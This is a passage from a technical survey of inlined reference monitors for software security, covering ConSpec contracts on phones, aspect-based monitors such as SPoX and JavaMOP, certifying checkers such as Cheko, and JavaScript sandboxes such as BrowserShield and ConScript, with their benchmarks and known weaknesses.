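Under `Session`, an application can evade the limit by restarting. Aktug and Naliuka added the wider scopes because S3MS case studies had found many realistic policies that depend on an application's whole history. PSLang, like most policy languages, did not distinguish the current run from earlier ones.

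None of the four scopes can express Alice's *daily* limit, because a guard can refer only to the policy's variables and the method's arguments and result, so it can't read the clock. The monitor has to get the date from another source. In the S3MS design for Java phones, described by Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues, a separate service supplied the date, time and battery state.

`Global` scope also conflicts with letting matched applications run unmonitored. Suppose Alice's limit of five messages covers the whole phone. Weather's contract allows one message, so it passes and runs without a monitor, and its message is not added to the shared count. HappyBirthday's monitor still allows five, so the phone can send six. Two applications with contracts for three messages each could also exceed the limit together, since each fits it alone. To enforce the limit, the phone would have to monitor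 every application that sends messages, or deduct each contract's maximum from the shared allowance.

### Matching a contract against a policy

A contract fits a policy if every sequence of events that the contract allows is also one that the policy allows. In terms of automata, the language of the contract (the set of sequences it accepts) must be a subset of the language of the policy:

L(contract) ⊆ L(policy)

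The phone can check whether a contract complies with a policy by running their automata together and looking for a sequence that the contract accepts and the policy rejects. It tracks pairs of states, with the contract's state first.

If a contract allows at most one message and a policy allows at most five, the search starts at (0, 0), and a send leads to (1, 1). The contract allows no further sends, so the search has covered everything the application might do. It found no violation, so the contract matches the policy.

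Suppose a chess game sends its moves as text messages, and its contract allows at most six. The search goes from (0, 0) to (5, 5). The contract allows another send from there but the policy doesn't, so the match fails, and the six sends are a counterexample. The phone then inlines a monitor. The game may never send six messages in practice, since a contract only gives an upper limit.

Matching also works for rules about the order of actions. Massacci and Siahaan (2009), in *Inclusion Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, use a contract that permits no connections after the application has opened the address book, and a policy that permits only secure connections afterward. The contract is stricter than the policy, so it matches. If the two rules were swapped, the match would fail because the contract would permit a secure connection after the address book was opened and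 the policy would not.

### Why the variables have limits

If the contract has *m* states and the policy has *n*, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the search must end. ConSpec requires `MAXINT` and `MAXLEN` to keep the number of states finite. Without a limit on integers, a policy could have infinitely many states. Two unlimited counters that a policy can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can answer the matching question for all such policies. Aktug and Naliuka give the same reason, in a shorter version of their paper, for not using a language as powerful as PSLang.

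Even a finite number of transitions can be too many to search. A rule that permits only web addresses starting with `https://` has a separate transition for every possible address, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 lower-case letters. Massacci and Siahaan therefore label each transition with a condition, such as "the address starts with `https://`", instead of a single event. At each step, the search passes one condition from the contract and one from the policy to a *solver*, a program that determines whether any event could satisfy both. The match fails if an event could satisfy both a condition that the contract allows and one that the policy forbids.

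They tested this on an HTC P3600, a phone with a 400 MHz processor and 64 MB of RAM. Each of eight ordinary rules took about four seconds, and a policy that counted up to 100 messages took 11.3 seconds. On a desktop computer, the test took 3.8 seconds when the contract and policy both counted to 10, and 15.2 seconds when both counted to 100. Massacci and Siahaan considered the delay on the phone manageable. The user waits only when installing an application, but a contract usually has several rules, and five that matched took 20 seconds in total.

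### A restricted language or a full one

PSLang and Polymer policies are *imperative*: the author writes instructions for the monitor. In a *declarative* language, the author describes which runs are acceptable and a tool determines how to check them. ConSpec lies between the two, because its updates are instructions but its guards and limits make the set of acceptable runs easy to compute. S3MS also supported a fully declarative language, 2D-LTL, in which authors write logical formulas about earlier events in the current run and in previous runs. Aktug and Naliuka preferred automata for contracts because it is hard to describe everything an application does with a few formulas.

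Here is the five-message policy as a sketch in Java:

```
class SmsLimit {
   private int sent = 0;

   void beforeSend (SmsMessage m) {
      if (sent >= 5)
         halt ("Message limit reached.");
      sent = sent + 1;
   }
}
```

For this rule, the choice hardly matters because both versions are short and a programmer could review either in a minute. It matters more when the rule is more complicated or a tool has to analyse the policy in advance.

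| Task | ConSpec | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Allow five messages to each recipient | needs a variable for every recipient, declared in advance | can keep a table of counts |
| Ask the user about the sixth message | works only if the application asks | the policy can open a window itself |
| Finish each check | always, since updates have no loops | depends on the author |
| Match against a contract | always possible in principle | no method works for every policy |
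| Review the policy | read the guards and assignments | read the policy and every routine it calls |

The best argument for a full language is that useful rules tend to need features that a restricted one lacks. Erlingsson and Schneider gave up SAL for this reason, and Aktug and Naliuka suggest adding lists and references to objects because real policies would benefit from them. Their table of possible extensions shows that a monitor could handle both, but matching could not. An author who needs a missing feature may put the logic in a helper routine outside the policy, where the analysis can't examine it. Java programmers also have years of practice and good testing tools. ConSpec doesn't make policies easy for non-programmers to write, either. *The S3MS.NET Run Time Monitor* (Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, 2009) describes writing a correct policy as "much like a programming task".

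Supporters of a restricted language can reply that a mistake in a policy is a security hole, and that testing covers only some of the runs in which the mistake might appear. A search of a ConSpec policy's states covers all of them. The same search can compare an old policy with its replacement and find anything that only the new one allows. With a Java policy, a reviewer has to find these differences by reading the code.

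Aktug and Naliuka also argued that nobody could prove PSLang's or Polymer's inlining correct, because neither language had a formal definition. That claim was too strong for Polymer, since Ligatti had published a formal model of its core in 2006. But that model doesn't make it possible to analyse every policy someone might write in Java.

In both kinds of language, a policy still misses any method its author leaves out, and matching doesn't help. Desmet and colleagues illustrate ConSpec with a policy that limits an application to sending 1,000 bytes over the network, but the policy names only one version of one `Send` method. In their later paper on the .NET monitor, they concede that such limits can be very hard to enforce, because looking up an address or following a redirect also causes traffic.

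Restricting the policy language is therefore worthwhile mainly when someone will analyse the policy before the program runs. In S3MS, that analysis required developers to supply contracts. If an application has no contract, the phone has to monitor it anyway, and a monitor could enforce the Java version of the policy just as well.

### The prototypes on phones

S3MS monitored .NET applications by rewriting them. Dragoni, Massacci and Naliuka (2008), in *An Inline Monitoring System for .NET Mobile Devices*, explain that changing the virtual machine would have required an agreement with Microsoft or Sun, which they expected to be harder to obtain than any technical result. The rewriter ran on the phone, so the user didn't have to trust an outside service. Before and after each method named in the policy, it inserted calls to a separate library that kept the policy's state and made the decisions.

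ConSpec's definition requires the monitor to terminate an application as soon as it breaks the policy, but this monitor raised an error instead. An application that handled the error could continue without the forbidden action. In a demonstration of a chess game played between two phones by text message, the game didn't handle the error, so it stopped when it exceeded the user's limit. Users picked one of four ready-made policies from a menu, and the researchers suggested that phone companies could write such policies as a paid service.

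Desmet and colleagues also tried the .NET monitor on an online role-playing game, and their students used it to enforce policies on an email program. They report no noticeable slowdown in the project's case studies but give no figures. The monitor did not support applications that use reflection, a minor restriction on phones because the mobile version of .NET lacked that feature. Aktug and Naliuka had defined monitoring only for single-threaded programs, but the .NET tool also handled multithreaded ones.

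Castrucci and colleagues put the Java prototype's checks into the library of an open-source Java runtime and left applications unchanged, so the monitor was not inlined. Instead of ConSpec, they used a policy language based on sequences of permitted actions. A second part of the monitor tested conditions at regular intervals, so it could stop an application that had failed to do something within ten seconds. A ConSpec monitor can't do this because it runs only when the application calls or returns from a method listed in its policy.

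On an HTC Universal phone, a program that opened ten web connections took 0.5 per cent longer with a one-rule policy and 2.6 per cent longer with ten rules. Castrucci and colleagues call this a worst case because most of the program's calls triggered checks. But opening a web connection is slow, so the same checks could add a much larger percentage to a faster operation.

These results weaken one argument for contracts. S3MS aimed to avoid monitoring where possible because it uses processor time and battery power, but checking a text message uses very little of either, while matching took seconds per rule. A stronger reason to match contracts is that the user learns before installing a game whether a monitor might stop it halfway through.

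In early 2008 the project's coordinator, Fabio Massacci, was trying to turn the work into a product. According to *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute* (2008), the project was registering "security-by-contract" as a trademark and planned to discuss what investors it needed. France Telecom, one of the partners, was finishing a report on commercial uses. But the industry did not take up the idea, and Apple's iOS and Google's Android, which soon dominated the market, did not use such contracts. Some of the Java researchers moved on to parental controls. Costa, la Torre and colleagues drew on S3MS for a phone monitor with rules such as "no Java games at school", and gave parents a graphical editor so they wouldn't need a policy language.

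## Aspects and certified monitors: removing the rewriter from what must be trusted

SASI, Naccio, PoET and Polymer each use a custom-written rewriter. Good existing tools for *aspect-oriented programming*, a general technique for inserting code at many points in a program, save most of the work of writing one. But these tools are large, and both they and the code they insert become part of the TCB. Some researchers therefore built a separate checker that examines each rewritten program, so that nobody has to trust the rewriter.

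### A ten-email limit as an aspect

Some requirements affect a program in many places. To log every file operation, for example, a programmer normally has to add code next to each one. Aspect-oriented programming lets the programmer write that code once, in an *aspect*. The aspect's *pointcut* describes a set of events, such as all calls to a certain method, and its *advice* is the code to run at those events. A tool called a *weaver* finds the matching places in the program and inserts the advice. AspectJ, a widely used extension of Java, works this way.

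An inlined monitor has the same structure. This aspect lets a program send ten emails per run:

```
aspect TenEmails {
   private static int sent = 0;

   pointcut sending () : call (* Mail.send (..));

   before () : sending () {
      if (sent >= 10)
         System.exit (1);
      sent = sent + 1;
   }
}
```

The pointcut `sending` matches every call to a `send` method of the class `Mail`. At the eleventh call, `sent` is 10, so the advice ends the program before the message leaves.

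With AspectJ, someone can build a monitor like this in minutes without writing any code that reads or changes bytecode, but trusting the result is harder. Advice can contain any Java code, and Hamlen and Jones point out in *Aspect-Oriented In-lined Reference Monitors* that weaving can make it behave in ways its author did not foresee. The advice itself can also be wrong. If a programmer typed `>` instead of `>=` in `TenEmails`, a tool could confirm that the weaver inserted the advice before every send, but the program could still send eleven messages.

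The weaver adds to the TCB too. *Aspect-Oriented Runtime Monitor Certification* (Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar, 2012) puts the S3MS project's inliner at over 900,000 lines of Java, including the underlying AspectJ system. SASI's Java prototype had about 8,000 lines. Weaving can also weaken the target's own protections. If an aspect is allowed to access a class's private variables, AspectJ 5 gives the class public methods for reading and changing them.

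### SPoX: policies without advice

SPoX (Security Policy XML), which Hamlen and Jones developed at the University of Texas at Dallas, keeps pointcuts but drops advice. A policy describes a security automaton whose transitions have pointcuts as labels. The ten-email limit looks like this in one version of the notation:

```
(state name="sent")
(forall "k" from 0 to 9
   (edge name="countSend"
      (call "Mail.send")
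      (nodes "sent" k, k+1)))
(edge name="eleventhSend"
   (call "Mail.send")
   (nodes "sent" 10, #))
```

The `forall` block stands for ten transitions, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on. The symbol `#` marks a violation. In SAL, an instruction with no transition halts the program, but in SPoX an event that matches no edge leaves the state unchanged. A variable can also belong to a single object, so a policy can allow ten reads of each file instead of ten reads in total.

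A SPoX policy specifies an automaton and contains no code to insert. The rewriter can add any checks that restrict the program to behavior the automaton allows. Whether a finished program satisfies the policy therefore doesn't depend on how the program was produced, so it can be checked independently.

This simplicity limits what SPoX can express. Its state variables hold only integers, its policies cannot call routines, and its only response to a violation is to end the program.

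### JavaMOP: a choice of notations

JavaMOP, from the University of Illinois, began as a tool for finding programming errors. *Security-Policy Monitoring and Enforcement with JavaMOP* (Hussein, Meredith and Roşu, 2012) applied it to security. A policy author defines events with AspectJ pointcuts, then describes the acceptable or forbidden sequences of events in one of several notations, including state machines, regular expressions, grammars and temporal logic (formulas about the order of events). JavaMOP turns the description into an aspect, which AspectJ weaves into the target.

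One policy prevents a bank employee from performing two different roles on the same loan. Its regular expression is

`internalRating+ | externalRating+ | loanApproval+`

where `+` means "one or more times" and `|` means "or". JavaMOP creates a separate monitor for each pair of employee and loan. An employee who has given loan 17 an internal rating therefore can't approve loan 17 but can still approve loan 18. A grammar can express rules that a regular expression cannot, such as one that requires a routine to release a lock as many times as it acquires it.

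When a sequence breaks the rule, JavaMOP runs a *handler*, which can contain any Java code. Handlers let JavaMOP enforce rules that SPoX can't, such as one that bars a financial analyst who has advised a company from seeing its competitors' files. But handlers also bring back the problem with advice. Hussein and colleagues also assume that the AspectJ compiler is correct.

Formal notation doesn't prevent mistakes either. Hussein and colleagues print a policy that should halt any program that uses both files and the network. Its handler runs if a file access implies an earlier network access, or if a network access implies an earlier file access. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so the second one is true at a program's first file access, and the handler halts the program even if it has never used the network. The version they tested evidently worked differently, since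 one test program triggered 1,388 of the policy's events without running the handler once.

They compared JavaMOP with SPoX and Polymer on 14 standard Java test programs. JavaMOP slowed no program by more than 5 per cent under any of four policies. SPoX caused almost no slowdown except on one program that uses files heavily, which it slowed by 16 or 17 per cent. Polymer, which they ran with three of the policies, slowed programs by up to 128 per cent. The measurements have a margin of error of three percentage points. JavaMOP had benefited from years of work on speed, which Polymer's designers had not made a priority.

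### SPoX on two real programs

The SPoX case studies show how much a policy author has to know about the target and its libraries. In *Enforcing IRM Security Policies*, Jones and Hamlen first applied a policy to Columba, an email program, to stop it from creating or opening files with `.exe` in their names, which should make it harder for a virus to spread through attachments.

The hard part was listing the methods that can access a file. Jones and Hamlen found a "surprisingly vast" number of them, including methods that create databases, which are also stored in files. They put the list in a pointcut library that an expert could maintain for other policy authors. They acknowledge that they compiled it informally and that a closer study would probably find more methods. The policy also banned `Runtime.exec`, which starts other programs. This disabled Columba's spell-checker, which is a separate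 program, so the policy's author would have to add an exception for it.

Rewriting Columba took about 28 seconds and enlarged its 2.8 MB file by 3.6 per cent. Jones and Hamlen noticed no slowdown but could not formally measure the effect on speed because Columba is interactive.

The second policy makes users of XNap, a file-sharing program, contribute files as well as take them. It keeps a counter that rises with each download and falls with each upload, and it halts XNap if the user tries to get more than two downloads ahead. Jones and Hamlen found the relevant methods by reading the program's disassembled bytecode. They acknowledge that a user can get around the policy by restarting XNap, which resets the counter, or by queuing uploads and then canceling them. The printed policy is also ambiguous in a way they don't mention. When the counter is at 2, a further download matches both an edge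 that raises it to 3 and an edge that marks a violation.

### Checking the output instead of the rewriter

*Certification* checks each program the rewriter produces, so nobody has to prove that the rewriter always works correctly. A rewritten program runs only if a small trusted checker can establish that it obeys the policy. Software fault isolation had already used such a checker, but only for its single rule about memory.

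Sridhar and Hamlen's *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification* gives two reasons to prefer this. First, rewriters change often, and each revision invalidates a proof about the old version. A tool that protects web users from malicious advertisements, for example, needs revision whenever a new attack appears. Second, checking is easier than it sounds, because the checker has to recognise only the kinds of checks that rewriters insert, rather than understand every possible program. Where it can't analyse the program's logic, the rewriter can insert an extra check to resolve the uncertainty.

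For most policies, no algorithm can identify exactly the programs that obey them, so a sound checker must reject some safe programs. Three systems implemented such checkers in different ways.

### Mobile: event histories as types

*Certified In-lined Reference Monitoring on .NET* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) presented Mobile, a version of .NET bytecode with added type annotations. A type normally records what kind of value something is, but in Mobile an object's type also records which security-relevant events have happened to it.

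Suppose a policy says that a program must open a web page before reading it, may read it at most three times, and must then close it. If the program opens a page and reads it twice, the type-checker gives the page object the history "open, read, read". The type-checker accepts a third read because the policy allows another read after that history, but it rejects a fourth.

The checker can follow an object this way only while a single routine holds it. Once the program stores the object where other code can reach it, the checker can no longer follow it, so Mobile requires the program to *pack* the object together with a number that represents its current state. Before using the object again, the program must *unpack* it and test the number. In the branch where the test succeeds, the checker has the object's history again and can approve the next event.

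The rewriter can then simply insert code at each security-relevant event that unpacks the object, tests its number, performs the event if the test allows it, and repacks the object with its new number. A better rewriter can skip the test where the types already prove that the event is allowed. Unpacking also empties the package, so two threads can't use the object at once. A second thread that tries to unpack it gets an error, which could disrupt a program that obeys the policy.

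The type-checker has about 1,000 lines of code, and the trusted packing routines have about ten. Hamlen and colleagues tested it on a small web server, with a policy that limited how many connections each network socket could accept. Rewriting took 0.12 seconds and checking 0.09. The rewritten server delivered data at 99.97 per cent of the original rate. They say that one small program is not a definitive test.

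Mobile can express only rules that apply separately to each object of a class. A rule for the whole program has to be expressed through a special global object. Mobile cannot express a rule that relates different objects, such as "every file opened for writing must have an encryptor attached". It also excludes reflection.

### Proof-carrying code: a proof that travels with the program

Security-by-contract let a developer inline a monitor for a ConSpec contract and ship a proof that the monitor was correct. In *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode*, the developer's computer generates this proof, so the phone only has to check it.

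The proof has to show that the inlined monitor's variables equal those of a *ghost monitor* at every method call and return. The ghost monitor is a set of annotations that describes how the policy's state should change at each event, and it never runs. The phone derives it from the contract, so a developer can't substitute a proof about an easier policy.

For example, a policy may forbid a program to send data after reading the phone's memory. Before each send, the inlined check ends the program if its `haveRead` variable is 1. The ghost monitor enters an error state if a send occurs when its own copy of the variable is true. The two copies match when the check begins. If the program passes the check, the inlined copy is 0, so the ghost copy is false and the send cannot cause an error.

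The phone needs this reasoning only for the inserted instructions. For everything else, it can use a simple scan to confirm that no instruction writes to the monitor's variables. The developer can therefore inline the checks in any way that allows a proof.

| | MobileJam (traffic reports) | Snake (game) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | connect to one web address only | no sending after reading phone memory |
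| Original size | 428.0 KB | 43.7 KB |
| Added by the monitor | 4.8 KB | 1.1 KB |
| Added by the proof | 20.6 KB | 2.6 KB |
| Inlining, on a computer | 10.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Generating the proof, on a computer | 4.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Checking the proof, on a phone | 0.098 s | 0.117 s |

The checker ran on an ordinary phone, a Sony Ericsson W810i. Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the argument that a valid proof guarantees that a program obeys the policy. The framework covers only single-threaded programs without reflection.

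### Cheko: tracing the email check

Cheko, the checker that Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar built for SPoX, needs no proof from the rewriter. It explores the rewritten program's possible paths using *abstract interpretation*, which tracks conditions that must hold on each path, such as "the count is between 0 and 9", instead of running the program on particular values.

For the ten-email policy, the SPoX rewriter inserts a check like this before each send:

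```
1  if (Monitor.sent >= 0 && Monitor.sent <= 9)
2     Monitor.next = Monitor.sent + 1;
3  if (Monitor.sent == 10)
4     System.exit (1);
5  Monitor.sent = Monitor.next;
6  Mail.send ();
```

Let *S* be the value of `Monitor.sent`, *T* the value of `Monitor.next`, and *A* the state of the policy's own automaton, which doesn't exist in the running program. Cheko must prove that *A* never becomes `#`. It assumes that *S*, *T* and *A* are equal when the check begins, and must prove that they are equal again at the end.

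Line 1 splits the analysis into two cases:

| After line | *S* starts between 0 and 9 | *S* starts at any other value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *A* = *S*, *T* = *S* + 1 | *A* = *S* = *T* |
| 4 | no change | *S* is not 10, or the program would have ended |
| 5 | *S* = *T* = *A* + 1 | *A* = *S* = *T* |
| 6 | the policy adds 1 to *A*, so *A* = *S* = *T* | the policy leaves *A* unchanged, so *A* = *S* = *T* |

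At line 6, Cheko checks every way the policy can respond to a send: add 1 if *A* is between 0 and 9, report a violation if *A* is 10, and otherwise do nothing. These three responses and the two cases give six combinations. Four of them, including both violations, contradict what Cheko has already established. The remaining two leave the variables equal, so Cheko accepts the code. The count starts at 0, so the case on the right never arises in practice, but Cheko checks it anyway.

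If the rewriter had left out lines 3 and 4, the case on the right would include *S* = 10. *A* would then also be 10 at the send, which would violate the policy, so Cheko would reject the program.

Analysing a whole program at this level of detail would take too long, so the rewriter marks the regions that contain its checks, and Cheko scans the rest only for unguarded events and changes to the monitor's variables. A wrong mark can slow Cheko down or make it reject a safe program, but can't make it accept an unsafe one, so the marks don't have to be trusted.

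### Twenty-five tests and a flaw in the rewriter

Hamlen and colleagues ran Cheko on 24 Java programs, one of them with two policies. The policies included bans on saving executable files, limits on login attempts, and protection against malicious database commands. In three tests they added some or all of the protective code by hand, such as code that encrypts and logs each email before sending it. Cheko verified these programs too, so an author can write custom advice without adding it to the TCB.

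Cheko at first rejected six of the programs because of a fault in the SPoX rewriter. Each of the six had a Java exception handler that caught any error within a stretch of code, and that stretch included the inserted checks. An error partway through a check could have passed control to the program's own handler and left the monitor's count wrong. Hamlen and colleagues edited the rewritten programs by hand to exclude the checks from the handlers' range, and all six then passed.

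Checking was slow. On a 2010-era laptop, the shortest test took 35 seconds, the median nearly 11 minutes and the longest three hours. Exploring possible states never took more than 196 seconds of a test. Hamlen and colleagues blame much of the rest on the prototype's engineering, such as passing data between its separate parts.

| | Mobile | Proof-carrying code | Cheko |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rewriter supplies | type annotations | a proof | optional hints |
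| Programs tested | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Checking time | 0.09 s | about 0.1 s on a phone | 35 s to 3 hours |
| Multithreaded programs | yes, with its own locking scheme | no | no |

Cheko is also a large program, with 5,200 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and 9,100 lines of Java. *A Service-oriented Approach to Mobile Code Security* (Jones and Hamlen, 2011) gives the SPoX rewriter's size as about 7,200 lines. The rewriter also relies on an outside library for reading and writing bytecode, and Cheko relies on a Prolog system. Hamlen and colleagues describe the rewriter as the larger component, but these counts don't support that. The reduction in trusted code is clear only in comparison with a monitor built on AspectJ. For SPoX, the main benefit was an independent second check, and the six rejections show that it was worth having.

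### What certification leaves trusted

A checker compares a program with a policy, so it can't detect a policy that fails to express what its author wanted. XNap passed Cheko's check against a policy that forbids free-riding, but certification doesn't stop users from restarting a program to reset its counter.

Sridhar and Hamlen argue that ConSpec contracts make this problem worse because they contain the code of the checks, which brings advice back into the TCB. This objection is fair for languages with unrestricted advice. It is weaker against ConSpec because ConSpec clauses can only test conditions and assign variables, and because the proof-carrying framework lets a developer implement those clauses in any way that allows a proof.

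The list of events must also be trusted. One policy in Cheko's tests forbids sending data after a program reads from the Windows directory. In the simplified form that Hamlen and colleagues print, the forbidden event is a call to `getOutputStream`, which gives a program a channel for sending data over a network connection. A program could call it first, then read a private file and send the contents through that channel. Cheko would accept the program because every check would be in its proper place.

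All three systems also depend on the virtual machine to enforce type safety, as SASI's Java prototype did. The proof-carrying framework treats each library method as a single step, so it can't detect a forbidden action that a method performs on the program's behalf.

None of the three checks transparency either, so a rewriter that made every program exit immediately would pass. Sridhar and Hamlen list transparency as an open problem, along with multithreaded programs. In those programs, "after" is ambiguous if a read and a send overlap.

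Their remaining problem is code that a program creates while it runs. JavaScript programs do this with `eval`, which runs text as code. In web advertising, a distributor would typically rewrite the ad and the viewer's computer would only check it, so no rewriter is available when the ad generates new code.

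## JavaScript in the browser: from BrowserShield to ConScript

The Java monitors could forbid programs to create code while running, because few needed to. A monitor for JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages, can't do the same without breaking many websites. It also has to handle scripts that arrive moments before they run, from suppliers the site's owner may hardly know. *JavaScript Sandboxing*, a 2016 survey by Van Acker and Sabelfeld, cites a finding by Nikiforakis and colleagues that 88 per cent of the 10,000 most popular websites loaded scripts from other suppliers in 2012.

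The browser's *same-origin policy* stops a script in one site's page from reading another site's data. But a script that a page loads from an outside supplier runs with all of that page's rights, so an advertisement's script on a webmail page can read the user's mail.

### Why JavaScript is harder to rewrite than bytecode

In Java bytecode, each call instruction names a class and a method, and the virtual machine enforces the types. JavaScript offers a rewriter much less to work with:

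- Scripts can build code from strings. `eval` runs any string as code, and a script can also write HTML that contains new scripts. In an example from Van Acker and Sabelfeld, a script asks the user to type a line and runs it only if its hash (a short fingerprint) matches a stored value. A tool that reads this script in advance can't practically work out what code will run.
- Scripts can redefine functions, including the methods that all strings or all objects share. A security check that uses such a method may end up running an attacker's version of it.
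- One function can have many names. After `f = document.write`, a call to `f` writes to the page without mentioning `write`.
- The monitor shares its variables' namespace with the target, and scripts can list an object's properties while they run. Java's type rules hide a monitor's variables, but a JavaScript monitor has to hide its own.

### BrowserShield: rewriting pages on the way to the browser

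*BrowserShield* (Reis, Dunagan and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to protect Internet Explorer users between the release of a security patch and its installation. Each policy recognises attempts to exploit one known flaw. For example, a page could overrun a block of memory in Internet Explorer by giving a frame both a very long name and a very long address. The policy for this flaw measures both and stops the page if they exceed the limit.

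A filter can easily apply this test to the HTML that arrives from a website. But a script could create the same frame later, and no algorithm can always predict whether it will. BrowserShield therefore places the test inside the page:

1. A company's firewall applies the policies to the page's HTML, wraps each script in a call to a translator, and adds a link to a JavaScript library that contains the translator.
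2. In the browser, the library translates each script just before it runs, so that its calls and property accesses go through an object named `bshield`.
3. When a script generates new HTML or code, `bshield` translates that too before passing it to the browser.

| Original code | Translated code |
|---|---|
| `show(x)` | `bshield.invokeFunc(show, x)` |
| `document.write(s)` | `bshield.invokeMeth(document, "write", s)` |
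| `item.text = t` | `bshield.propWrite(item, "text", t)` |

The translated code passes the function itself to `bshield`, which can then identify it under any name. The translator adds an underscore to any variable named `bshield` in the original code, to keep scripts from accessing the real `bshield`. It also keeps a copy of each script's original text, so a script that reads its own code gets the original version.

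Reis and colleagues examined the 19 Internet Explorer vulnerabilities behind Microsoft's critical patches of 2005. They judged that BrowserShield could block the 12 that involved HTML, scripts or browser extensions, and could help a network filter block two more. Existing filters and anti-virus tools could handle the other five. BrowserShield and the existing tools together would have covered all eight of the year's Internet Explorer patches, compared with one for the existing tools alone.

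Most of this was analysis on paper. The researchers tested three vulnerabilities, one of them from 2004, with pages that crashed an unpatched browser. None of the pages crashed the browser when BrowserShield was used.

The prototype had more trouble with ordinary pages. Of 250 pages sampled from popular search results, it displayed 70 correctly. Reis and colleagues attribute the failures to unfinished parts of the prototype, such as bugs in its JavaScript parser. They also timed individual JavaScript operations after translation:

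| Operation | Time as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 1.00 |
| Swapping two images on the page | 1.07 |
| Calling an empty function | 44.8 |
| Setting an object's property | 342 |

Reis and colleagues timed whole pages separately, using only the 70 that the prototype could display. On average, a page took 1.7 seconds longer to appear. The average for the ten slowest pages rose from 3.9 to 10.2 seconds, and nearly half of the increase came from translating HTML and scripts in the browser. The firewall did less processing, and its processor use rose from 15.0 to 18.3 per cent.

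A company that rewrites pages at the firewall can respond to a newly discovered flaw by updating the firewall alone, as a BrowserShield designer explained in an article by Microsoft. But a firewall can't read encrypted pages unless the company decrypts them there. BrowserShield must also interpret every page exactly as the browser does, because any difference might let an attack through or break a harmless page.

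### Self-protecting JavaScript: wrapping the built-in functions

Phung, Sands and Chudnov (2009), in *Lightweight Self-Protecting JavaScript*, avoided translation by replacing the browser's built-in functions before any other script in the page ran. This code, for instance, lets a page display at most two alert boxes:

```
(function () {
   var original = window.alert;
   var shown = 0;
   window.alert = function (text) {
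      if (shown < 2) {
         shown = shown + 1;
         original (text);
      }
   };
}) ();
```

Other scripts can't refer to `original` or `shown`, because both exist only inside the outer function. They can only call the replacement, which ignores the third request. Code that a script generates later calls the same replacement, so the monitor doesn't have to find or parse that code. The site's own server can add the wrappers, and visitors can use any browser.

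Phung and colleagues showed in a formal model that the method can enforce security automata. According to Van Acker and Sabelfeld, it slowed individual operations in small tests by an average factor of 6.33, but slowed larger-scale tests by 5.37 per cent.

In a real browser, the guarantee depends on wrapping every route to a function. Magazinius and two of the original designers reported a range of vulnerabilities in a 2012 follow-up, *Safe Wrappers and Sane Policies for Self Protecting JavaScript*. Some built-in functions had other names that the wrappers didn't cover. A script could also create a new frame and use that frame's own unwrapped functions. The original design blocked one path into such frames but missed others. Scripts could also get the original functions from the wrappers by redefining shared methods that the wrappers used.

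The repairs disconnect a wrapper's objects from these shared methods and convert each argument to its expected type before the policy examines it. Policy authors still have to cover every alias. Phung's later *Sandboxing JavaScript via Libraries and Wrappers* puts untrusted code inside a sandbox library. A basic policy applies to all code in the sandbox, and each application can add its own rules that depend on past events. Phung tried this design on Google Maps and other widely used scripts.

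### ConScript: advice inside the JavaScript engine

Meyerovich and Livshits, in *CONSCRIPT* (2010), moved the hook into the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs scripts. They modified the engine of Internet Explorer 8 so that a page could attach advice to a function. This policy restricts `eval` to reading JSON, a text format for data:

```
let parse = JSON.parse;
around (eval, function (original, text) {
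   curse ();
   return parse (text);
});
```

ConScript's `around` takes a reference to the function itself, whereas AspectJ's pointcuts match functions by name. The JavaScript engine keeps one record for each function, and ConScript stores a pointer to the advice in that record. Every alias refers to the same record, so calling the function under any name runs the advice. The engine has no such record for functions that the rest of the browser supplies, such as those that change the page, so ConScript uses a lookup table for them. Another hook, `aroundScript`, receives the text of each new script before the engine parses it and can return different text to run.

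Meyerovich and Livshits wrote 17 policies. Some control which scripts can run, while others limit pop-up windows or require a secure connection for passwords. One policy, which is close to the read-then-send rule, prevents a page from creating links to other sites once it has read a cookie (data that a site stores in the browser, such as a login token).

### How a correct hook can run a broken policy

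Even with every alias covered, a policy of a few lines can fail. Suppose a policy lets scripts send messages only to addresses on a list. It looks up the address and, if the address is there, calls the original function. Meyerovich and Livshits found four ways around an obvious version of this policy:

| What the attacker does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supplies an object that turns into a trusted address when first read and a hostile one the next time | The policy checks one address and the browser uses the other. |
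| Redefines `call`, the method that the policy uses to run the original function | The attacker's code runs while the advice is off. |
| Adds a hostile address to the object from which all others inherit | The list appears to contain the address. |
| Attaches hidden code to an inherited property | The code gets hold of the list and edits it. |

Meyerovich and Livshits built a type system to catch such mistakes. It labels each value according to whether it belongs to the policy, comes from the browser's original environment, or could come from an untrusted script. It rejects a policy that could pass its own objects to untrusted code, or that calls a function an attacker could have replaced. Policy writers also get safer operations, such as `toPrimitive`, which converts an argument to a plain value once. Only policies have to pass the type-checker, so website developers can leave their scripts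 unchanged. Meyerovich and Livshits offer no formal proof that the system works, because they found no usable formal model of JavaScript that included these attacks.

The type system also misses at least one serious mistake. To avoid an endless loop, ConScript switches off a function's advice when the advice starts, and switches it back on when the advice calls the original function. Advice that doesn't make this call has to run `curse` to switch itself back on. The paper's opening example, another policy that restricts `eval` to JSON, does neither, although Meyerovich and Livshits describe it as passing the type-checker. Under their rules, the policy would check a script's first call to `eval` and then let the second run any code. A later version in the same paper includes `curse`.

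### Generating policies automatically

Generating policies automatically could avoid some of these errors. Meyerovich and Livshits tried this in two ways. One used Script#, which translates C# into JavaScript. In C#, only code in the same class can call a private method, but the translation loses this protection. The generated policy sets a flag when a public method of the class starts and clears it when the method ends. Private methods run only while the flag is set.

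The other approach records which browser functions a site uses during normal operation, then blocks dangerous ones it never used. If a malicious email got past Gmail's filters, its script could not call the blocked functions. The generated policies raised no false alarms in the researchers' tests, but the paper reports no trial against a real attack. A legitimate feature that nobody used during the recording could also stop working.

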